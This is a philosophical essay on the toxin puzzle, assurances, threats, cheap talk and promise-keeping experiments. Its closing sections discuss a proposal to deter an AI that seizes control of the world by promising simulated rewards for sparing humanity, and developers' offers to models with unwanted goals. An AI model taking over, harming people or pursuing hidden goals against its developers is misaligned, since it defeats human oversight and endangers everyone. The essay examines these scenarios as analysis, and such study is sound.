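Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. An infallible brain scanner will check her intention. If she passes, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she will be free to keep it without drinking the toxin.

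At first she thinks this is easy money, since she can form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow. But if that is her plan at midnight, she does not intend to drink. Her son suggests arranging a penalty in case she doesn't drink, such as forfeiting all her assets to her least favorite political party or being killed by someone she hires. The contract rules out such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. She looks for evidence that earlier winners were the people who drank, but nobody has had the offer before. As midnight approaches, she is gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the toxin.

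Kavka explains her difficulty by taking an intention to be a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act. The money gives her a reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink. If an intention were a command that people give themselves, she could give it at midnight and collect the money. People cannot intend something just because it would pay, any more than they can believe something just because they would like to.

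Spelled out, the argument that a rational agent cannot win has four premises:

1. An agent can intend to do something only if she expects to do it.
2. She knows that she will still be rational tomorrow, and a rational agent does what she has most reason to do.
3. What she has most reason to do at any moment depends only on the consequences of her options from then on.
4. Tomorrow afternoon, the only consequence of drinking will be a day's illness.

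She therefore expects not to drink the toxin, so she cannot intend to. By the same reasoning, the traveler expects not to pay the $100, so the traveler cannot intend to pay and is left in the desert.

Kavka accepts the conclusion that the agent cannot win. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, rejects the premise that only later consequences count and thinks the rational agent drinks. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, writes about promises and threats, but his view that an agent could have good reason to stop being rational clearly applies here too, since it means she need not expect to be rational tomorrow. A person who would lose faith in herself by backing out can deny that illness is the only consequence. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, doubts that intending to do something requires expecting to do it, but he substitutes another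 condition and agrees that the agent cannot win.

A less accurate scanner would not help her. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, models the offer with a fallible lie detector and puts the accuracy of present methods at 70% to 80% for both truthful and untruthful speakers. At 75% accuracy, someone who says she will drink has a 75% chance of the million if she is sincere and a 25% chance if she is not, so sincerity is worth an extra $500,000 on average. But this only gives her another reason to have the intention. Wapner concludes that the course his model recommends is irrational, which makes the model useless to a rational player.

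Yet people seem to accept similar offers all the time. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, imagines paying someone thirty dollars now to mow his lawn during the ten weeks he will be away. She sincerely agrees and takes the money. Mowing the lawn now would take effort and gain her nothing more, but nobody would call her irrational for doing it.

### The two farmers

Gauthier's main example is a pair of farmers, adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbor's a week after that. Both do better working together than alone. He will help her first if he expects her to help him in return. But she is selling her farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, where she is unlikely to meet anyone from the district again, and she doesn't care about him either way. Once he has helped her, helping him is a pure cost. The following numbers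 come from a later version of the story:

| | Farmer | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Each harvests alone | 5 | 9 |
| Each helps the other | 8 | 10 |
| He helps her and she does not help him | 10 | 0 |

The neighbor gets 9 by staying on his own farm. If he helps her, he gets 10 when she follows through and nothing when she doesn't. He therefore needs the probability that she will follow through to be above 0.9, much higher than the driver's threshold of 0.6.

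Gauthier assumes that the neighbor is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer a poor deceiver. He limits his argument to such situations, which he thinks are common enough to matter. He calls what the farmer offers an "assurance" because it is more than a statement of intention but carries none of the moral weight of a promise.

She can sincerely assure her neighbor that she will help, then change her mind and leave for Florida without helping. But she cannot plan to do this, because if she has already decided to break the assurance, she isn't sincere when she gives it. So she cannot plan on the outcome worth 10. The best plan she can choose is to give the assurance, accept his help and return it, which is worth 8 to her, compared with 5 for harvesting alone. Gauthier proposes that she has reason to help him because helping is part of the best course of action she could have chosen.

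Gauthier then imagines an objector who accepts that this is a reason, but thinks the farmer has a better reason not to help, because by then helping will only leave her worse off. He answers that a rational farmer would know this in advance. She would expect to act on the better reason, so she could not sincerely give the assurance, and she would harvest alone. The reason to return the other farmer's help therefore has to be the stronger one at his harvest, when she must act on it.

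The objector next suggests that the weights of her reasons change. The best overall plan matters most while she is looking for help, but the burden of returning the help matters most once she has received it. Gauthier allows that reasons can gain and lose weight, but says she cannot take advantage of a change she foresees. If she knows the burden will matter most to her at her neighbor's harvest, she cannot now give an assurance that requires it to matter less.

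The objector can still propose that the farmer persuade herself of something false. On this proposal, returning the help will be irrational, but she will do better if she believes it is rational. Gauthier agrees about how she should deliberate, but denies that deliberating this way is irrational. He thinks the objector assumes that each act has its own standard of success, just as each belief has truth as its standard. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if it does most for the agent's life as a whole, including the acts it makes possible. This farmer gets 5 if she looks only at later consequences and 8 if she takes her assurance into account. The second way of deliberating is therefore rational for her, and so is the act it leads to.

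Treating every assurance this way would be absurd. Suppose someone sincerely promises to meet an acquaintance tomorrow come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier thinks she should stay at home. He considers excusing people from any assurance that it was irrational to give, but this would excuse too much. A buyer who offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50 has also made a mistake. If the owner knew that this buyer refused to pay whenever she later found her offer too generous, he would not hand over the item.

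His test is to compare honoring the assurance with never having given one. If the object is worth more than $100 to the buyer, she is still better off than if she had made no offer, so she should pay. The woman with the interview would have done better to say nothing, so she may stay at home. The farmer gets 8 instead of 5 and should help. The traveler, who would otherwise have died in the desert, should pay the driver.

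By the same test, the woman with the toxin should drink it, since she is better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than with neither. Gauthier points out that it would be worth spending a wretched night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock on the vial, if the billionaire accepted that as proof of her intention. Deciding to drink would get her the same money without the bad night. His opponents reply that the decision would be good for her, but that drinking would still be irrational. Gauthier answers that a rational person would then have to outwit her own rationality.

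Kavka had already written that someone with good reason to intend an act and none to perform it must give up rational action, rational intention, or some part of their own rationality. The main question is whether an earlier intention can by itself be a reason to act. Howard Sobel, whom Mintoff quotes, finds the idea mysterious and likens it to a conjuror's "presto!"

### Threats that fail

Gauthier treats threats differently. Suppose two farms share a lane to the public road that both farmers have always maintained. The farmer farther from the road now plans to stop, because he expects the nearer one to maintain it alone. She threatens to let the lane fall apart if he stops. If he believes her, he keeps working and she gets what she wanted. If he ignores her and she carries out the threat, she has no usable lane, which is worse for her than if she had never made the threat and had maintained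 the lane alone.

The farmer who returns her neighbor's help is better off than if she had said nothing, but a threatener who carries out a failed threat is worse off. By the same test, carrying out the threat is irrational. The threatener can see this in advance, so she cannot sincerely make the threat.

This was awkward for Gauthier, who had defended the rationality of deterrence in the 1980s. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) gives the earlier argument that if intending to retaliate is best for the agent, the intention is rational, and if the intention is rational, so is retaliating.

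A version of the harvest story in which luck matters shows the appeal of Gauthier's earlier view. Mutual help is worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. On average it is worth 6.4, more than the 5 she gets alone, so giving the assurance seems worthwhile. But if her luck is bad, honoring the assurance leaves her with 0, when she would have had 5 if she had never given it, so under the test she need not honor it. She can therefore sincerely say only that she will help if her luck is good. That gives the neighbor a 0.8 chance of getting her help, and he needs 0.9. On the earlier view, she would have asked only whether giving the assurance was rational given what she knew at the time. It was, so she would have kept it whatever her luck, and he would have helped her.

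Gauthier gave up this view because an agent makes a threat believing it is her best course, and learns that it was not when the threat fails. Carrying out the threat would mean disregarding what she has learned. A farmer whose neighbor has just helped her learns no such thing, because she gave her assurance to get that help.

Adopting a policy lets her take more risks. Gauthier's example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. The firm may lose more than it gains in a particular price war, but if it is still better off than it would have been without the policy, retaliating is rational. The unlucky farmer could reason similarly if she were staying. Each risky assurance is worth 1.4 more to her on average than working alone, so she could expect four more harvests under the policy to make up for the 5 she loses this year.

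Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it. No policy can make up for that disaster, so he concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat, even if it is very unlikely to fail and would be her best protection. He admits that his theory therefore doesn't always let an agent do as well as possible. He thinks no theory could, because what looks best before a threat fails may look disastrous afterwards.

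He later moved further from the orthodox view. According to *Rational Deliberation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his last essays replace it with a theory based on cooperation and Pareto-optimality, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. On that theory, it is rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Rational to acquire, irrational to act on

Parfit thinks that in Gauthier's cases, as in his own example of the night in the desert, becoming trustworthy can be rational even if keeping the promise is not. In another of his examples, two people share a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition that one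 had good reason to acquire, the second man should refuse to hand over the coconut and die.

Gauthier once accepted this, but later required that the agent still have reason to think acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit therefore changes the example. The disposition has already saved the man's life once, so it has benefited him overall, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Keeping the coconut would still be mad. *Assure and Threaten* also seems open to this objection, because it lets past gains from a policy justify an act that leaves the agent worse off.

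Gauthier could instead say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having that disposition benefits the agent. Parfit thinks Gauthier could then no longer show that it is rational to keep the promises he wants to defend. Being trustworthy benefits the farmer while she is asking for help, but it no longer does at her neighbor's harvest, unless she is negotiating something else at the time.

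In Parfit's other example, which he takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realizes that threats are now pointless. Taking the drug was rational. Under its influence, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This does nothing to convince the robber, who already knows about the drug, but it results from a useful disposition, so Gauthier has to call it rational. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and it does seem a strange use of the word.

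The farmer, however, has to convince her neighbor by next week. Suppose she accepts Parfit's view and believes that returning the help will be irrational. She could still sincerely say she will help, because people can expect themselves to act irrationally. For example, the man with the drug could truthfully have said beforehand that he would not open the safe. But because she thinks her reasons for helping are too weak, she needs some other basis for expecting to help. An upbringing that made it hard for her to break her word would provide one. Hypnosis or a drug might too, although Parfit notes that both have disadvantages.

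If she has none of these, more thinking won't help, because her reasons will favor Florida each time she considers them. She could try to believe that helping is rational, but as Parfit says, it is not easy to acquire a belief just because having it would be useful. On his view, a trustworthy person can give the assurance, and other people can become trustworthy if they have the time and the means. An indifferent farmer who has only a week and her own reasoning can do neither. The woman with the toxin is in the same position, since her contract excludes hypnosis.

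In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) asks what the new disposition would consist of. It might be a mechanism that makes the farmer cooperate whatever she prefers at the time. She would then want to be rid of it as soon as her neighbor had helped her, so it would reassure him only if she couldn't get rid of it. Or it might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh what she would gain by leaving. MacIntosh favors this second interpretation, under which helping is what she most wants to do, so her assurance is easy to give and rational to keep. But she is no longer the indifferent person in Gauthier's story, and her neighbor would want to know whether the new preference will last until his crops are in.

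### Reasons to stand by a resolution

Eve lacked the inner power to bind herself when Satan offered her the apple. Sobel compares this power to a pair of handcuffs. Someone who wanted to be sure of not answering the door could handcuff herself to the stove, or do the same sort of thing "all in her head". Mintoff objects that binding herself this way would not give her an intention. People who intend an act favor it, can reconsider if they learn something new, and plan how to carry it out. Someone in handcuffs may be desperate to open the door, cannot reconsider, and has nothing to plan. A scanner that detects intentions would therefore not find one.

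A promise to oneself requires no such power. Kavka mentions such a promise in passing and says it would help only those strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from one. In 1975 the psychiatrist George Ainslie described a mechanism, the private side bet, that makes such people seem less strange. A person making this bet stakes her confidence in her future resolutions on keeping the present one. If the woman pours the toxin away, she will find it harder to trust herself the next time she resolves to do something difficult, which gives her a reason to drink it despite its ill effects.

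The agent's self-trust need not be worth anything near a million dollars, but it has to outweigh a day's illness, or $100 in the traveler's case. It still matters to the farmer once she is in Florida and her old neighbors' opinion of her no longer does. The method fails when following through would be worse for the agent than losing her self-trust, or when she has few decisions left to make. It is also weak if she can tell herself that offers from eccentric billionaires don't count.

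The philosopher Edward McClennen defends a more direct solution called resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses the best plan and then carries it out because it is her plan, even if she would otherwise prefer something else by then. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a strong form of resolution, in which the agent acts on how she ranked her options when she made the resolution. Such an agent would win the million and drink the toxin. She would also keep the farmer's unlucky assurance, much as she would on Gauthier's earlier view. The notes include the objection that she has too little to do when the time comes, like a machine locked into its plan. They contrast her with a "sophisticated" agent, who acts on her ranking at the time of action and so gives in to temptation.

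In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (2009) looks for a position between resolute and sophisticated choice. As Alberts summarizes it in *Bratman on Intending*, his objection is that a resolute agent cannot change course when she has come to rank her options differently, while a sophisticated agent changes course when she should not. Bratman adds the condition that the agent must expect to regret abandoning her intention and not to regret following through.

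Ulysses, walking home past the bar, meets this condition because by the end of the evening he will be glad if he went home and sorry if he stopped for a drink. The woman with the toxin does not meet it, because she would regret drinking the toxin and would not regret pouring it away. The farmer doesn't seem to meet it either, since as Gauthier describes her, she would feel no regret in Florida about having skipped the work. Someone who would be ashamed for years of skipping the work could give the assurance.

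In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman also emphasizes that people often keep to a plan without deciding to, because they habitually don't reopen settled questions. He limits his defense of this habit to avoid "rule-worship", which is following a rule even where breaking it would plainly be better. The habit raises the possibility that the woman could win her million by arranging not to think about the toxin again.

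Hinchman tests the idea by giving her an important lecture to prepare. Reconsidering the question would distract her, which would be worse for her than the illness. In another version, a second billionaire will pay her a second million for keeping the intention until noon without reconsidering it. She now expects to regret reopening the question and not to regret drinking, so she satisfies Bratman's condition. Hinchman now thinks she can't form the intention in this case, though he once thought she could. She has a good reason not to think about drinking but still has no reason to drink. The second million, like the first, is a payment for being in a certain state of mind.

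In Hinchman's view, someone who forms an intention must expect that it will later be reasonable to act on it out of trust in the self who formed it. She must hope to avoid what Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, calls "trust-regret", which she would feel if she looked back and wondered how she could have trusted that intention. In a paper on narrative, Hinchman (2017) adds that committing oneself involves expecting to be swept along later by the story one is living out. It is hard to see what story would lead the woman to drink from the vial once the money was in her account.

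### Making sense to oneself or to the other person

The farmer has to be sincere because she is a bad liar. The philosopher David Velleman argues that even a good liar has some reason to be sincere. In Hinchman's reconstruction, someone in a prisoner's dilemma says she will cooperate but plans to defect. Velleman thinks she cannot act well unless she understands what she is doing, and that her plan must make sense from the other player's point of view as well as her own. She therefore imagines him seeing through the plan, which makes it pointless, so she should drop it. But if he sees that she has dropped it, he will trust her, and the plan would work after all. She never arrives at a stable view of what she is doing. She avoids this problem if she decides to present herself honestly. Velleman grants that a large enough gain may still make it worth trying to win the other player's trust while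 planning to defect.

Hinchman replies that she could look at her plan through the eyes of an accomplice. He also sees through it, but that gives her no reason to drop it, and the plan makes perfect sense to him. He doesn't have to exist, as long as she can imagine him. This seems right, since swindlers who work in pairs understand what they are doing.

If so, reflection alone will not make a skilled deceiver sincere, because she needs to be sincere only if the people she deals with can detect insincerity. A farmer who could lie well would get 10. Parfit similarly thinks Gauthier's argument can work only if people have no rational hope of deceiving each other.

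Hinchman thinks that an agent who commits herself has to make sense to her own later self, who will look back after she has acted. This requirement doesn't involve the person she wants to convince. That person may well doubt an intention that makes perfect sense to her, and believe one that does not.

### Signs that the reasoning has not worked

An agent can check her reasoning before she meets a predictor. It is a bad sign if she expects to decide again when the time comes. Gauthier argues that the farmer cannot sincerely assure her neighbor that she will help with his harvest if she intends even to consider breaking her word when it comes. She would then be prepared to break it if that looked best, however sure she is that it won't. To test herself, she can picture the moment in detail, with her own crops in the barn and the car packed for Florida. If she pictures herself deciding whether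 to go, she has not yet made up her mind to stay and help.

An agent should also check whether her reasons are reasons to act or only reasons to have the intention. *Reasons to Intend* compares intentions with beliefs. Believing that Trump is a good president might improve someone's chances of getting a job, but she cannot form the belief for that reason. The paper uses cases like the toxin puzzle to illustrate that it seems equally impossible to form an intention for the benefits of having it. An agent can list her reasons and cross out any that would be just as good if she had the intention and never acted on it. In the toxin puzzle, she has to cross out the million, because she would receive it for the intention alone. On Kavka's view, she then has no reason to drink. If she has made a private side bet, she still has a reason to drink, which is to protect her self-trust. If she agrees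 with Gauthier, she can say that drinking is part of the best plan she could have chosen.

It is also a bad sign if she cannot say what would release her. An assurance, like a policy, can reasonably have an exception for facts she could not have foreseen, and Gauthier also lets her change her mind if her values change. If she says that nothing could release her, she has made the same promise as the woman with the interview, and a sensible listener will doubt that she would keep it. If she says that she will know when the time comes, she is still planning to decide then. The farmer might tell her neighbor that she will not come if he fails to help her or if she breaks a leg, but that she will come even if she finds an early buyer for the farm.

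## Announcing the policy publicly

The farmer in Gauthier's example gives her assurance to one neighbor. She could also announce to the whole village that she always returns help with a harvest. This would be a declaration, a public statement of a policy with no penalty attached beyond what publicity itself brings. Making the announcement is easy if she intends to help, and just as easy if she plans to leave for Florida instead.

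### When talk tells the listener nothing

Economists call statements that are free to make and bind nobody "cheap talk". In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player's payoff is 4 higher if her partner cooperates, whatever she plans to do herself. If he might return cooperation, she wants him to expect it from her, so players of every kind say "I will cooperate". The statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so he learns nothing from it. Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, add that even a prisoner who believes his partner's promise to cooperate does best by betraying that partner.

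In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk can be just as empty when both players would be glad to keep their word. His example was a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch hares alone. The speaker's payoff comes first:

| | Listener hunts stag | Listener hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Speaker hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

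The listener should risk hunting the stag only if he thinks the probability *p* that the speaker will join him is above 7/8, since the stag is worth 9*p* to him and hares are worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*). Suppose she tells him that she will hunt the stag. If he believes her, he will hunt it too, and she then does best by keeping her word, because the stag gives her 9 and hares would give her 8. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) call a message like hers self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to act on it once the listener believed it.

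But suppose she is cautious and has already decided to hunt hares. She gets 8 if he goes after the stag and 7 if he hunts hares too, so she wants him to believe that she will hunt the stag even though she won't. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true, and hers does not meet that condition. Aumann concluded that the listener should ignore it.

A small change in the payoffs makes the message self-signaling. Suppose that hares are easier to catch when two people drive them, so that someone hunting them alone gets only 6:

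| | Listener hunts stag | Listener hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 6 |
| **Speaker hunts hare** | 6, 0 | 7, 7 |

A speaker who has decided to hunt hares now wants the listener to hunt hares too, so she has no reason to make him go after the stag. The listener can therefore believe her if she says that she will hunt the stag.

The traveler's "I will pay" fails both tests. Once the driver has believed her and taken her to town, she does better by keeping the $100, and in the desert she wants him to believe her whether or not she means it. The same is true of the farmer. If they cared only about money and crops, neither could gain by making a declaration.

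Farrell and Rabin argue that cheap talk is sometimes credible but does not generally lead people to efficient outcomes. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* supports this position with a laboratory experiment in which people played three simple games. Some players knew nothing about their opponents, some exchanged cheap talk with them, and some saw what their opponents had done in the previous round. Both talk and observation led to more cooperation and higher payoffs than no information, though neither worked perfectly. Which helped more depended on the game, which is consistent with Farrell and Rabin's analysis.

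### What publicity can add

A public statement can put a reputation at stake. Suppose the farmer is staying in the district after all. Breaking her word gains her 2 this year, because she gets 10 instead of 8. If people find out and stop exchanging help with her, she loses 3 at each later harvest, when she gets 5 instead of 8. With *n* harvests to come and a probability *d* that the district learns of the breach, keeping her word pays when

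3 × *n* × *d* > 2.

If she gave the assurance privately, she could deny it, so *d* might be only 0.3 and she would need at least three more harvests to make honesty worthwhile. If she gave it in the village hall, *d* might be 0.9, and one more harvest would be enough. Even a predictor who considers only incentives could then rely on her. This works much like external binding, except that she hands nothing over and her neighbors impose the penalty by deciding whom to help. It would not help the farmer in the original story, who has no more harvests in the district.

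A promise can also give her a duty, or a fear of guilt, that she still has in Florida. Whether this is strong enough to make her keep the promise depends on the person. The neighbor must still judge her character, but he can now focus on how she treats her promises.

Reputation and guilt give the farmer more reason to keep her word when her announcement is specific. If she declares only that she "stands by her neighbors", she can skip the harvest and claim that she stood by them in spirit. A promise to work two full days for anyone who has worked two for her lets the whole district check whether she kept it, and makes it harder for her to persuade herself in Florida that she did.

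A declaration may also be worth more if the speaker made it before she knew what was at stake. Every traveler stranded in the desert has a reason to say that she pays her rescuers. Ten years earlier, when she expected no breakdown, she would have written to a newspaper about it only if she cared about the subject. Suppose 20% of reliable travelers once wrote such a letter and 5% of unreliable ones did. The letter then has a likelihood ratio of 4, well above the 1.5 that the driver needs when half of all travelers are reliable. This depends on the letters having had no obvious use when they were written, because unreliable travelers will write them too once they learn that drivers check for them.

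### Promises in experiments and on television

In *Promises and Partnership*, the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) tested whether promises matter when nobody's reputation is at stake. Each pair of anonymous players played once. The first player could stay out, which gave each of them $5, or trust the second player. The second player could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. A first player who ended up with nothing could not tell whether her partner had taken the $14 or she had lost the die roll.

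Rolling was worth $10 to the first player on average, so she gained by trusting her partner if the probability that he would roll was above one half. Without communication, 44% of second players chose to roll. When they could first send a message in their own words, which many used to make a promise, 67% did. The share of first players who trusted their partners rose from 56% to 74%. A first player who cared only about her average winnings should have stayed out when there were no messages and trusted when there were, so in this game communication changed what a well-informed predictor should do.

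Charness and Dufwenberg explained promise-keeping by guilt aversion. A promise leads the other person to expect cooperation, and people dislike letting others down. Second players who thought their partners expected them to cooperate were more likely to do so, which supports this explanation. But people might also keep promises simply because they made them, whatever anyone expects. The two explanations are hard to separate because a promise usually creates an expectation that it will be kept.

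*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Christoph Vanberg, 2008) separated the effect of having made a promise from the effect of the recipient's expectations by switching partners. Two people exchanged messages before learning which of them would make the decision. The experimenter then moved half of the deciders to a new recipient and showed them what someone else had promised that recipient. The recipients did not know about the switch. A decider could therefore face a recipient who expected him to roll because of someone else's promise.

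About 73% of deciders rolled after making a promise to their own recipient, compared with about 54% of those whose new recipient had a promise from somebody else. Deciders believed that the two groups of recipients expected much the same of them, so the rates should have been similar if only expectations mattered. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from having made the promise oneself.

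This suggests that a declaration can change what a person later does, even when nobody could identify a breach. But a 73% chance of following through would be enough only for the driver, who needs 60%, and not for the farmer's neighbor, who needs 90%. The sums in these experiments were also small, and a decider gave up only $4 by keeping his promise.

The stakes are higher on the British television show *Golden Balls*, which sometimes offered its finalists tens of thousands of pounds. The two finalists talk in front of the cameras and then secretly choose to split or steal. If both split, they share the prize. If only one steals, that player takes it all, and if both steal, they get nothing. *Malleable Lies* (Uyanga Turmunkh, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder, 2019) studied which of the contestants' statements came before cooperation, classifying each statement by whether it was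 explicit and whether it was unconditional.

"I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I'd like us both to go home happy" only implies an intention, and "I'll split if you do" has a condition attached. Contestants whose statements were implicit or conditional were less likely to cooperate. The researchers think that people who plan to steal still dislike telling a plain lie, so they choose words that they can later interpret as true. Predictors can therefore test a vague speaker by asking her for an explicit, unconditional statement and seeing whether she will make it. However, the contestants chose their own words, and a thief who knew that the other player was using this test would have a stronger reason to lie outright.

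### A model of public commitments

Krellner and Han ask whether the habit of keeping public promises could spread through a population of self-interested players. Earlier models let partners agree on compensation for a breach, which works only if someone can make the defector pay. Krellner and Han leave compensation out. In their model, two players drawn at random from a population of 100 play a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by *b*. Before playing, each decides whether to offer a commitment to cooperate. If both offer, they make a public agreement, which lowers each player's payoff by *k*. If only one offers, there is no agreement and neither is obliged to cooperate.

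Everyone else watches how players act under an agreement, and comes to think well of those who cooperate and badly of those who defect. Observers ignore what players do without an agreement. Each observer judges independently and, with probability ε, mistakes cooperation for defection or the reverse.

A player may offer commitments always, never, or only to people she thinks well of. She may also cooperate always, never, or only under an agreement. Combining these rules gives nine strategies. Krellner and Han propose the strategy of offering commitments only to people the player thinks well of and cooperating only under an agreement. Its main rivals are "fakers", who make agreements and then defect.

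In a very large population, a share 1 − ε of observers think well of players who keep their agreements, and a share ε think well of fakers. If observers err 10% of the time, these shares are 90% and 10%, so one observer's good opinion has a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose that nearly everyone follows the proposed strategy. Two such players trust each other, and so reach an agreement, in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of their meetings. A faker who offers to commit to everyone finds a partner 10% of the time. Their average payoffs are

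0.81 × (*b* − 1 − *k*) for a player who keeps agreements, and 0.1 × (*b* − *k*) for the faker.

With a benefit *b* of 3 and an agreement cost *k* of 0.2, keeping agreements yields about 1.46 and breaking them about 0.28. Keeping agreements yields more whenever *b* − *k* is above about 1.14, so the benefit of cooperation needs to be only slightly greater than its cost.

By the same arithmetic, someone who keeps agreements but never checks her partners' names would reach an agreement in 90% of her meetings and earn 1.62, more than those who check. This is a possible weakness, because if such trusting players became common, fakers could exploit them at every meeting. In Krellner and Han's simulations, however, the strategy that checks remained highly prevalent, and cooperation was frequent.

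The agreements also solve a problem in earlier models of reputation. Suppose Ann refuses to cooperate with Bob because she thinks he is a cheat. An observer who thinks well of Bob sees her refusal as unjustified and lowers his opinion of her. Others then refuse to cooperate with Ann, and the disagreements spread. In Krellner and Han's model, Ann declines to make an agreement with Bob, and nobody judges her for how she then treats him. Observers may still disagree about Bob, but this no longer affects their opinion of Ann.

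For this to work, everyone must know without error whether two players have an agreement, which may be one reason people make wedding vows in front of witnesses. The model also assumes that future partners have seen or will hear how a player behaved. A traveler could use a reputation like this only with a driver who had heard about her, for example from other drivers, or who could look up her record before deciding.

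### Declaring a policy to a predictor who can simulate

The traveler's declaration matters to a predictor who simulates her only if it changes what she would do at the cash machine. Vanberg's experiment suggests that it might, because people are more likely to do something if they remember promising to do it.

In a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, David Matolcsi proposed a plan to protect humanity from an AI that seizes control of the world. The people announcing the policy might not be the ones who would have to carry it out. The plan relies on the possible futures in which no such takeover happens and humanity, with the help of friendly AIs, settles much of the universe. People in those futures would run convincing simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. If a simulated AI took over but left its humans alone, the people running the simulation would reward it with ten real planets.

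An AI that took over the real world could not be sure that it was not in one of these simulations. Leaving humans the Earth would cost it one planet if its world was real and gain it ten if the world was a simulation whose makers paid. If *q* is the probability of the second case, an AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare humanity when

10*q* > 1 − *q*, that is, when *q* > 1/11.

This threshold is much lower than the driver's, but the people who would have to pay have already survived, so paying can no longer help them. They are in the same position as the agent in counterfactual mugging who has seen the coin land on tails.

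One reader objected that people today cannot make this commitment, because nothing they do now would bind them after such a great change. Matolcsi replied that he was afraid for everyone he loved and knew that this feeling would stop once they were safe, so he wanted his present self to yell at his future self to pay anyway. The reader compared this to a child vowing to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up, a vow he would ignore as an adult.

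Matolcsi thought the adult might well keep a solemn vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures, which is closer to what the plan requires. The reader answered that future people may not feel they owe their former selves anything, and may mind giving up resources more than we would. An extra dollar means little to a rich person today, but people who wanted to fill the universe with good lives could use every planet. Another participant knew a few adults who had made such commitments to themselves, but said he would not believe most people who claimed they would follow through.

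Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory mentioned earlier, doubted that the survivors would have enough resources to keep the promise. He suspects that our success or failure is already largely settled, so that if we fail, very few versions of the same people succeed in other quantum branches. If success required 75 fair coin tosses to all land the right way, he estimated, the survivors could hardly secure a single star for the losers, even by giving up everything they owned. A declaration cannot solve this problem, because there may still be too few survivors to keep the promise. Soares also argued that the survivors would not know which AIs to simulate, but he dropped that objection after discussing it privately with Matolcsi.

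Soares said he would not need an earlier vow to pay the driver in the desert. When he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert, so he pays. If he is right about himself, a predictor who could follow his reasoning would see that he would pay, even if he had never declared it.

A newly powerful AI may not be able to simulate a civilization that lies in the future or in another branch of reality. One participant pointed out that the AI's decisions would require the greatest sacrifices during the takeover and just afterwards, when its ability to predict might still be limited. It would then have to judge from documents, much as a statistical predictor does. Matolcsi hoped his article would be one of these documents and show that people like us do carry out such plans. But his promise is not self-signaling, because anyone who fears an AI takeover wants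 the AI to believe that humans will keep such promises, whether or not he would keep them himself.

Reputation can't help much here either. *Acausal Trade* describes cooperation between agents who cannot interact at all, perhaps because they are too far apart for light to travel between them. Since neither can retaliate or learn what the other did, each has to rely on predicting the other. If survivors in another branch broke the promise, the AI in our world would never find out.

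By declaring their policy, the payers could still tell the AI what they want. This matters even if the AI can simulate them, because it has to think of an act before it can predict whether humans would pay for it. Matolcsi specified that he would pay for leaving humans alive and free on Earth and would reduce the payment for every person killed. One participant doubted that advance commitments mattered much but agreed that a clear statement of the payment policy would make the AI's prediction easier.

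After the discussion, Matolcsi made a weaker promise. If humanity succeeds and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening the earlier time was. He will then argue for the plan and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it, provided that humanity would give up only a small fraction of the universe and nobody has found a new reason against the plan. He asked others who shared his concern to add similar promises, to signal to future AIs that people were serious. The new promise is easier to keep, but it is also conditional, like the statements associated with less cooperation on *Golden Balls*. An AI reading it would have to guess how readily he would accept a new reason against the plan once he was safe.

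### A developer's promise to its own models

AI developers face a more immediate version of this problem if they want to make honest offers to their own models. A company might want to offer a reward to a model that has unwanted goals in return for its help. Here the company is the agent, and the model has to predict whether the company will keep its word. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organization Forethought, is a sample policy that such a company could adopt. Forethought presents it as a rough draft and is unsure that it is the best approach.

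A model has good reasons to doubt an offer. Developers test models in many invented situations, partly to check that they will not help with, for example, chemical or biological weapons, so an offer may be another test. Outsiders can pretend to speak for the company, and no law forbids defrauding an AI.

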